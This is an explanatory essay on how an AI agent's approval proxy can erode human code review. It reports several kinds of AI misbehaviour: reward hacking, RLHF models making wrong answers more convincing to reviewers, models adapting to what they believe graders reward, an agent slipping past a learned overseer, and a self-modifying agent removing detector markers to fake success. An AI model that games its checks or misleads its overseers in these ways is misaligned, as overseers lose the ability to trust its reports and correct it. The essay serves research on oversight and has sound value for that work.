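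## What happens when proposals are chosen because they will be approved?

A coding agent that submits only the draft its approval proxy scores highest could end up choosing changes that the engineer approves by mistake, as Yudkowsky feared in 2015. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen even if nobody intends it and the proxy has no overall bias.

### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose the agent writes 100 drafts of every change. Each draft has a true quality that nobody can observe, and the proxy's score is that quality plus an error. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft picked at random then has an expected quality and an expected error of 0.

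The scores vary more than quality does because the error varies too. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning draft has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.54. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, about 1.77.

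| Drafts per change | Winner's expected score | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The selection is still worthwhile. An agent that could observe quality directly would reach 2.51 with 100 drafts, so selecting by the proxy achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. But anyone who treats the score as the draft's actual quality will think the winner is twice as good as it is. If the developers tested the proxy on randomly chosen drafts, they would find no bias, because the errors average out to zero across all 100,000 drafts the agent writes in a month. The bias appears only among the 1,000 winners, which are the only drafts the engineer sees.

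Whether the reviewer notices an error depends on its source. Sometimes the proxy mispredicts her, and she rejects a change it rated highly. Other times it correctly predicts that she will overrate a change, and she doesn't notice the error. Suppose each kind accounts for half of the error variance. The draft the proxy rates highest out of 100 then has a quality of 1.77, but she rates it 2.66, which is 0.89 too high. If the developers improve the proxy until it predicts her perfectly, the chosen draft's quality rises to 2.05, but the amount by which she overrates it also rises, to 1.02.

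This changes if the errors have *heavier tails* than quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Suppose 1% of drafts contain something, such as an unusual phrase in the description, that makes the proxy score them 10 points too high. The chance of getting at least one such draft is about 10% with ten drafts per change and 63% with 100. When one appears, an overscored draft almost always wins, although it is barely better than a random one. Going from ten drafts to 100 raises the winner's average score from about 3 to about 8, but lowers its average quality from about 1.0 to about 0.8.

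If rarer errors are larger still, a longer search will find those too. When errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of very heavy tails, the draft chosen from 100 has an expected quality of only about 0.06. The draft chosen from 1,000 has an expected quality below 0.01, which is hardly better than picking a draft at random.

### An early experiment with Atari games

The earliest direct experiment on a learned substitute for a reviewer ran into an error of this kind. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning agent to learn a game without ever making a catastrophic move. Such an agent normally has to make a bad move to find out that it is bad, so a person had to block catastrophic moves before the agent made them.

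The researchers chose three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. One researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its move with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

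A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these interventions. The researchers set its cut-off to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it blocked some harmless moves. After that, the human stopped watching, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The researchers penalised other agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to be because agents that had learned to avoid the zone no longer experienced the penalty, forgot the lesson, and had to relearn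 it from time to time.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from a catastrophe. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than it could on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, and for a long time the agent rarely died. But after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker did not intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

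Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from. After retraining, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.002 for the earlier Blocker and 0.005 with no overseer. So the humans' labelling errors probably caused some of the earlier Blocker's weakness. Even the improved rate would mean about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames.

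The agent didn't need to know what a Blocker was or how it worked. It tried many actions, one got past the Blocker and earned points, and training made the agent repeat it more often. The researchers describe this as a random search for inputs that fool the classifier. In Pong, where the forbidden zone was easy to recognise, even an agent trained to enter it found no way past the Blocker. The danger therefore depends on both whether the overseer misses some forbidden actions and whether the agent gains anything by taking them.

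Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour their method requires:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time per observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed as examples to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that caused catastrophes this rarely, someone would have had to watch for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples.

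The coding agent's developers could face the same problem. If they need 120 rejections to train a proxy, collecting them takes four months when the engineer rejects 30 changes a month, but ten years if the agent improves until she rejects only one a month. An agent that has learned to submit only what she will approve would slow the collection of rejections just as much, even if its changes were no better.

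### Selecting harder against a reward model

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then either selected outputs that scored well with the proxies or trained a language model to produce them.

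As the selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. To measure the strength of selection, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model would have written otherwise. If the model writes n drafts and keeps the best, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 drafts. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed this curve closely:

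gold score = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected draft is on average no better than one picked at random. Because the divergence grows slowly with n, reaching that point can take a very large number of drafts. If the peak were at 100 drafts, the curve would reach zero at about five million. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different form but also rose and then fell.

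Normal errors like those in the worked example can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues use the same model of quality plus error and show that the expected quality at a given score is

score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

when both averages are zero. In the worked example this fraction is one half. Whatever the fraction is, quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore think the fall mostly comes from outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

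Larger proxies and more training data led to higher peaks, and fresh feedback should help as well. Under simplifying assumptions, training in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, raises the final gold score by βd log k. The new proxies would correct some of the errors on unfamiliar outputs, but they would not remove ordinary noise or mistakes in the feedback itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want, because their gold model is correct by definition.

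Later work has clarified how much the data limit the benefit of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove that if quality is normally distributed, the gain from selection cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. A system can make an informed choice only among outputs it has data about, and M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs. The best of m normal draws grows only as √log m, so extra data soon help very little. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

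The experiments matched this prediction closely, even when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the best of a series of normal draws with noisy information, which is nearly the agent's situation with its 100 drafts. Their result also implies that the number of drafts should grow at most roughly in proportion to the amount of data. But they did not test human preferences or actual reinforcement learning, and they measured each curve's peak rather than the damage beyond it.

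*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models that give their judgements in words. Models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests than models that answered directly, but they were usually worse as a guide for training. Partly trained reward models sometimes worked better than fully trained ones. Accuracy on similar held-out examples did not by itself predict how useful a model would be in training. So the proxy that best predicts the engineer's past decisions may not be the best for choosing what she sees next.

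### Wrong answers that convince people

These experiments use a reward model in place of the human, so they can't show whether selection also fools real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write short programs. The question-answering model's reward came from reward models based on human judgements. For the programs, the researchers watched their reviewers work and found that the reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available, which was in effect a proxy for approval. This crude proxy predicted the reviewers' ratings better than true correctness did, with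 a correlation of 0.59 instead of 0.49, and nearly as well as one reviewer's ratings predicted another's (0.63).

Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval rate | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
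|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, although each question had only two options and guessing would have been wrong half the time. When checking programs, reviewers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before.

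The models' mistakes had become harder for people to notice. The question-answering model made up statistics or quoted selectively, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. Wrong programs had fewer readable parts, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. Some programs passed every test a reviewer wrote, though training had never included those tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full official test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it often failed the reviewer's first test.

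When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models were right more often, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The problem would also be hard to detect from inside the model. A method that detects deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these programs.

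These were small models by today's standards, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. But a later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar effect with other kinds of misleading language. Training with human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading, problems that would not have shown up in the ratings alone.

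### Do language models have an internal picture of their graders?

The agent in Road Runner found a gap by accident. A language model could in principle deliberately work out what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward. This is hard to test because a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

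*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a test if the instructions stated the grader's preference.

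They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training had apparently made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

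The same trend appeared with harmless preferences in programming style, such as which kind of loop to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or the company's leadership. Its choices changed little in comparisons without a grader. Some of the comparisons used an EU regulation that the researchers had invented, which OpenAI describes as a control the model was unlikely to care much about. The effect was larger in a model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted that model's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

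The models also mention graders in their *chain of thought*, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that, during the same training, o3 increasingly reasoned about rewards and oversight and searched its working environment for a grader. In one type of task, this happened even though its reasoning did not get longer overall. Later alignment training reduced such reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task.

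If the model writes less about graders, that does not prove it has stopped reasoning about them, and OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether it has. Højmark and colleagues note that some reasoning about graders shows up only in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such "unverbalized grader awareness" during training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, speculated openly about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it.

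A simpler experiment suggests that the models respond to the idea of a reward, not to hints in general. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model followed a hint that would raise its "reward", and during training it also increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss".

In another test, by contrast, the model seemed to know very little about its grader. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as financial regulations. The model being trained proposed a plan, and a different language model simulated the consequences and calculated a score. In the systems based on real regulations, the models rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed, although nobody had asked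 them to find loopholes during training.

To find out whether the model was exploiting the rules or just the simulator's preferences, the researchers collected 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one had scored points. When asked which plan would score higher, the model was right 53.7% of the time. Most of this small advantage over chance came from a tendency to pick whichever plan it saw first. It picked the first plan 66.0% of the time when that plan was the correct answer and 58.5% of the time when it was not.

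These findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A model can learn that graders exist and that their wishes matter without being able to predict a particular grader's verdict on two plausible plans. The two groups also studied different models, and Liu and colleagues trained for only ten rounds on each system of rules. Their question tests what a model can predict when asked, so it might miss things the model has learned that affect its behaviour in other ways.

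There is good evidence that large models have a general picture of graders after extensive reinforcement learning, and that it influences what the models do. However, the strongest results come from versions without safety training. In everyday use, OpenAI confirmed this kind of reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. The evidence that models have a detailed and accurate picture of one specific reviewer is much weaker. But Liu and colleagues' results show that models can learn to exploit loopholes without such a picture, as happened in Road Runner.

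### Three reasons an approval rate can rise

If the engineer starts approving more of the agent's changes, the agent may be doing better work. It may also have learned her taste, such as a preference for short edits, without getting better or worse at avoiding faults. Or it may have found her blind spots, so she now misses faults she would have noticed before.

Suppose she used to approve 800 of 1,000 changes a month. Of the 1,000, 200 were faulty and she approved 80 of those, and of the 800 sound changes she approved 720. Her approval rate now rises to 88%:

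| | Faulty changes submitted | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 80 | 720 of 800 | 800 |
| Better work | 40 | 16 | 864 of 960 | 880 |
| Learned taste | 200 | 80 | 800 of 800 | 880 |
| Exploited blind spots | 200 | 160 | 720 of 800 | 880 |

The same 88% can mean 16 faulty changes a month or 160. To find out which, someone has to check whether each change in a random sample is sound, either by reviewing it at length or by waiting to see what happens. The sample must include changes the engineer rejected, or it will not show how often she catches faults. If the agent has improved, the sample will contain fewer faulty changes, but she will approve the same share of those as before. If it has learned her taste, she will reject fewer sound changes. If it has found her blind spots, she will approve a larger share of the faulty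 ones.

A random sample of 200 changes would contain about 40 faulty ones, unless the agent's work had improved. The reviewer would previously have approved about 16 of those, but she would have approved about 32 if the agent had found her blind spots. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. But at two hours per change, the review would take 400 hours, and the sample would have to be larger if faults were rarer. Even a long review could not establish whether some changes are sound.

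Adding a second engineer is an easier but less conclusive test, because a drop in approvals could reflect either the first engineer's taste or her blind spots. If both engineers approve equally often, the work may really be better, or they may share a blind spot. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study had similar blind spots, and 90% of those who judged programs made more mistakes after the model was trained than before.

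More than one of these effects can happen at once. In the worked example, choosing the best of 100 drafts improved the changes but also made the engineer overrate them. Suppose the agent's selection cuts faulty changes from 200 to 100 a month, but the engineer now approves 80% of the faulty ones instead of 40%. The agent's work has improved, but 80 faulty changes still get through every month, as before.

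## By what steps does the prediction replace the person?

An approval proxy can take over most of an engineer's reviewing without anyone deciding that it should. Its role can grow through small changes to the gate's settings, each of which saves her time. In the running example, the growth might go through five stages:

| What the proxy does | Changes she decides each month | What she no longer sees |
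|---|---|---|
| Shows her a predicted chance of approval for each change | 1,000 | Any change without a prediction beside it |
| Drops proposals it expects her to reject | 1,000, because the agent writes others instead | The agent's worst ideas |
| Sorts her queue by predicted approval | 1,000 | Easy and difficult changes mixed together |
| Approves the easy cases | 100 | Routine work |
| Decides everything except rare exceptions | 5 | Nearly everything, including most borderline cases |

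Even the first stage can make the proxy look better than it is. Suppose it used to disagree with the engineer about 30 of the 1,000 changes. Once she sees its prediction before she reads each change, she goes along with it in half of those cases. Agreement rises from 97% to 98.5% although the proxy's predictions haven't changed, and the developers may take the increase as a reason to give it more to do. They could avoid the problem by hiding the prediction until she has decided.

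When the proxy starts dropping proposals, the reviewer loses information about the agent. If the agent proposes twice in a month to switch off its own logging, somebody should find out why. But the proxy correctly predicts that she would reject both proposals and drops them, so she never learns that the agent made them.

Sorting the queue by predicted approval affects which changes get her full attention. If the likeliest approvals come first, she is already tired when she reaches the doubtful changes. If the likeliest approvals come last, she barely reads them, and after a few months of that, letting the gate approve them will seem like a small step.

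That step helps, because she can now spend 96 minutes on each of the remaining 100 changes instead of just under ten. It can also be reversible. In Hedwig, a developer can withdraw trust from a single topic. In Shukla and colleagues' example, the topic is APIs, and every later API change then triggers a question, however many the developer approved before. But she needs a reason to withdraw trust, and she is less likely to find one in changes she doesn't read.

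Some developers already approve some agent actions without close review, even without a proxy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports on 202 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning, architecture or security also approved more actions without close review, so they may be paying the least attention in the areas they delegate most.

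The evidence on finished code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests get no review and that automated agents do much of the reviewing on the rest. The humans involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. But the paper also describes a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people.

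### Errors that never enter the training data

Once the gate passes 900 of the 1,000 changes, the engineer decides on only the other 100. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term *selective labels* for this kind of gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In one of their examples, a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail, so the known outcomes don't represent everyone who came before the judge.

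The gap can hide a growing disagreement between the proxy and the engineer. Suppose the company starts storing medical records in March, and the engineer would now reject any edit that copies records into temporary files. She approved dozens of such edits before March, so the proxy gives new ones a 97% chance of approval and the gate passes them without showing them to her. She never gets to reject one, so the proxy can't learn that she has changed her mind. Meanwhile, the proxy keeps improving on the 100 changes she does see.

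| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the gate, and she would have approved | 895 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Sent to her, and the proxy predicted her decision | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Measured agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Real agreement | 98.5% | 90.5% |

The developers can calculate agreement only from the changes she sees, so their figure rises while real agreement falls. Without further assumptions, a measured 95% is compatible with real agreement anywhere between 9.5% and 99.5%, because she might agree with the gate on all of the other 900 changes or on none of them.

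In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses an example from lending to explain what such data can and cannot show. If loan officers approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows which of them was right, but if they refused a loan that the system would have approved, there is no repayment record. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that assumes first that all of these refused applicants would have defaulted, and then that all would have repaid. The true result lies between these two extremes, and the range widens as the share of cases with unknown outcomes grows.

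Researchers can narrow the range by comparing decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers because a lenient judge's cases reveal outcomes that a strict judge's cases would not. This comparison isn't possible when one engineer makes every decision at a single gate.

Another common correction gives extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. But it requires every case to have had some chance of being observed, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement often isn't met when people always decide certain cases the same way. It also isn't met when a gate has a fixed cut-off, because a change with a score of 0.97 has no chance of reaching the engineer. The paper suggests treating the experts' consistency as evidence, which here would mean assuming the engineer would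 still approve the kinds of change she always approved before. This is reasonable as long as her standards stay the same, but it gives the wrong answer for the medical records.

More recent theory has not removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, chance determines which ones have labels, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. If the human also used information the algorithm lacks, the paper gives only a range.

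Code review differs from lending because the changes the gate approves take effect. The developers can watch for outages and data loss among the 900, even though they don't know what the engineer would have decided. For the proposals the proxy dropped, they have neither her decision nor an outcome. The lending methods also assume that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. An agent that edits its own code breaks this assumption, because a change the gate passes in March can affect how well April's changes work.

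### How the record gets worse

Selective labels leave gaps in the record, but the labels that remain can also become misleading, for example when the reviewer is tired. Suppose the engineer sees 20 edits of a certain kind in the mornings and rejects two, then sees 60 more in the late afternoons and rejects none. Her logged approval rate is 97.5%, above the gate's cut-off of 0.95, although she approves only 90% when she is rested. The gate will therefore stop showing her these edits. With less to review, she may be less tired and make better decisions, but only about other kinds of change. The developers could reduce the problem by including the time of day in the data and having the proxy predict her morning decisions.

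The proxy's own approvals can also end up in its training data. Suppose the engineer has approved 39 of 40 similar changes, and the gate passes the next 360 without her. If the developers retrain the proxy on every approved change, the data will include 399 approvals out of 400. The proxy's confidence rises from 97.5% to 99.75%, although the engineer made none of the 360 new decisions.

These extra approvals also make the proxy harder to correct. If she finds three of the changes in the codebase and reverses them, her own record drops to 39 approvals out of 43, or 91%, and the gate starts sending her such changes again. In the mixed record, approval falls only to 99%, so the gate keeps passing them. Hedwig avoids this by updating its weights only after a developer's decision. It is harder to stop the engineer from treating the codebase as precedent. She may approve an edit because the code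 already contains 50 like it, most of which she never reviewed.

Finally, the engineer may become a worse reviewer. In a year at the fourth stage, she looks at 1,200 changes while the gate passes up to 10,800 without her. Even if her skills don't decline, she knows less and less of the code that each new change depends on. The changes she still sees are the difficult ones, where that knowledge matters most. Her decisions on them are now the proxy's only new training data.

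There is little measured evidence for this. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers, and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code as a leading concern. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Balepur and colleagues found that students who used coding agents did better at first but understood the code less well. Those students were using agents to complete tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether an experienced reviewer loses skill when she reviews less. Researchers could test that by planting the same faults before and after a year of reduced reviewing and comparing how many she catches.

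### Proposals that nobody makes

An agent can also learn not to write changes that its reviewer would reject. Developers then have no rejected drafts to keep or count, as they could if a separate proxy dropped the proposals after the agent wrote them.

In 1937, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a similar effect among people, which he called the "rule of anticipated reactions". *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates it with a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority is likely to accept. Congress passes all of them, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress, because the president has already adapted the bills to what its members want.

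By the same reasoning, a 100% approval rate doesn't show that the agent controls the engineer. The objections it expects from her may influence every change it writes, so she can shape the changes without rejecting any or making the decisions herself. This may be a benefit, because the agent applies her standards to all 1,000 changes, including those she has no time to read, and she doesn't have to repeat the same objection every week.

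Whether the prediction is a benefit depends on which of the reviewer's reactions the agent predicts. An agent that predicts her considered approval would not propose the edit that reruns failed tests, but one that predicts her quick decision would, and it might avoid only the harmful changes she is likely to notice. Both agents could have the same approval rate.

The agent can also be wrong about what the engineer wants. Bachrach and Baratz suggest a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone reluctantly does what they think another person wants, then learns they were wrong. Suppose the engineer rejected two redesigns of the test system three years ago because a release was due that week. The agent stops proposing redesigns, although she would now welcome one. It can find this out only by proposing one, which it has learned not to do.

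Bachrach and Baratz use the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of manipulating values and institutions to limit decisions to "safe" issues. An agent that has learned to submit small, uncontroversial edits could produce a similar result without intending to. The engineer would approve hundreds of repairs to the test system each year, and nobody would ask her whether to replace it.

### When the proxy approves its own successor

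The agent may eventually propose a change to the proxy itself, such as a faster version that gives the same answer as the current proxy on 99% of recent changes. If the current proxy predicts a 96% chance that the engineer would approve the replacement, the gate passes it.

If the proxy wrongly approves its successor, the successor judges everything that follows, including any proposal to bring the old version back, whereas a wrongly approved ordinary edit leaves the standard unchanged for later edits and for any proposal to undo the mistake. The 96% also rests on less evidence than the same score for an ordinary edit, since her log may contain thousands of decisions about routine code but only two or three about proxies.

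Changing the agent carries a related risk. A new version may write kinds of code that the old one never did, and the proxy has none of the reviewer's decisions about such code to draw on. If the agent and the proxy both run on the same language model, replacing that model changes both at once.

Small losses can add up over many replacements. If each new proxy keeps 99% of the previous one's agreement with the engineer, and nobody repairs the loss, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains after 100 replacements. It makes a large difference if the developers use some of her new decisions to repair part of the accumulated loss each time:

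| Replacements | No repair | A tenth of the loss repaired each time | Half repaired each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 92% | 99% |

Comparing each proxy only with the previous one would not reveal the problem, since all 100 replacements would pass a test that required 98% agreement. The developers would have to compare the latest proxy with the engineer, ideally on randomly chosen changes.

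The 37% figure is a simplification because it counts only the cases in which no replacement changed the answer. With only two possible answers, some changed answers would change back by chance. If each replacement changed a random 1% of answers, the last proxy would agree with the first about 57% of the time. Real errors probably aren't random, though. If every replacement makes the same mistakes, agreement might stay at 99%, but the remaining 1% could include every change that affects what the engineer can see.

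### Proof and tests as grounds for a replacement

A system could require proof that a replacement is better instead of relying on predicted approval. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. The system starts with formal descriptions of its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and a *utility function*, a formula that defines success. It then searches for a proof that switching to new code now would bring higher utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

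Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. A proof would also guarantee less than the engineer needs, because it concerns only the utility function, and nobody has a formula for what she would approve after long thought. If the developers used the current proxy's score as the utility function, the machine could prove that a successor would score higher, but the proxy's mistakes would carry over to the successor.

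*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with tests. Its system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system selects an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score.

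After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers did not change the underlying language model during a run, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working. Many of these improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

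No human approved the individual changes, although the researchers confined the agents to a sandbox and monitored them. Tests can accept improvements that nobody could prove, but they measure only what their designers thought to include. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to stop inventing the results of tools they had not used. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. It had been told to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

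The engineer faces the same danger if the agent can edit the logs or tests that she and the proxy use to judge it. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive outside the agents' control, although they suggest making these rules editable in future. They also mention that a part the system cannot modify could evaluate and stop the rest. For the coding agent, that part would have to include the gate, its cut-off and the logs.

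A high score today also doesn't show that an agent will produce good successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how well an agent and its descendants, together called a *clade*, perform. Developers could judge a proxy in the same way, since much of the harm from a bad proxy may come from the replacements it approves. But they would have to let the proxy approve several generations of replacements in a copy of the system before they knew the result.

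### When the proposer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The engineer could use a different automatic reviewer to judge the new proxy. This helps only as far as the second reviewer catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of changes correctly. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong in 10% of the cases where the first was wrong, and they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time, the second is wrong in 55% of those cases where the first was wrong.

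Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent errors:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, this gives (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers' version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

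In one study, nine language models judged other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

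*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. Both studies mainly used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well behind the best, so neither shows how often a current coding agent and its reviewer overlook the same fault.

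Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to code review. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from a third company did no better than Opus. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

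Using a different type of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge. The cause might be similar training, unstated conventions, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

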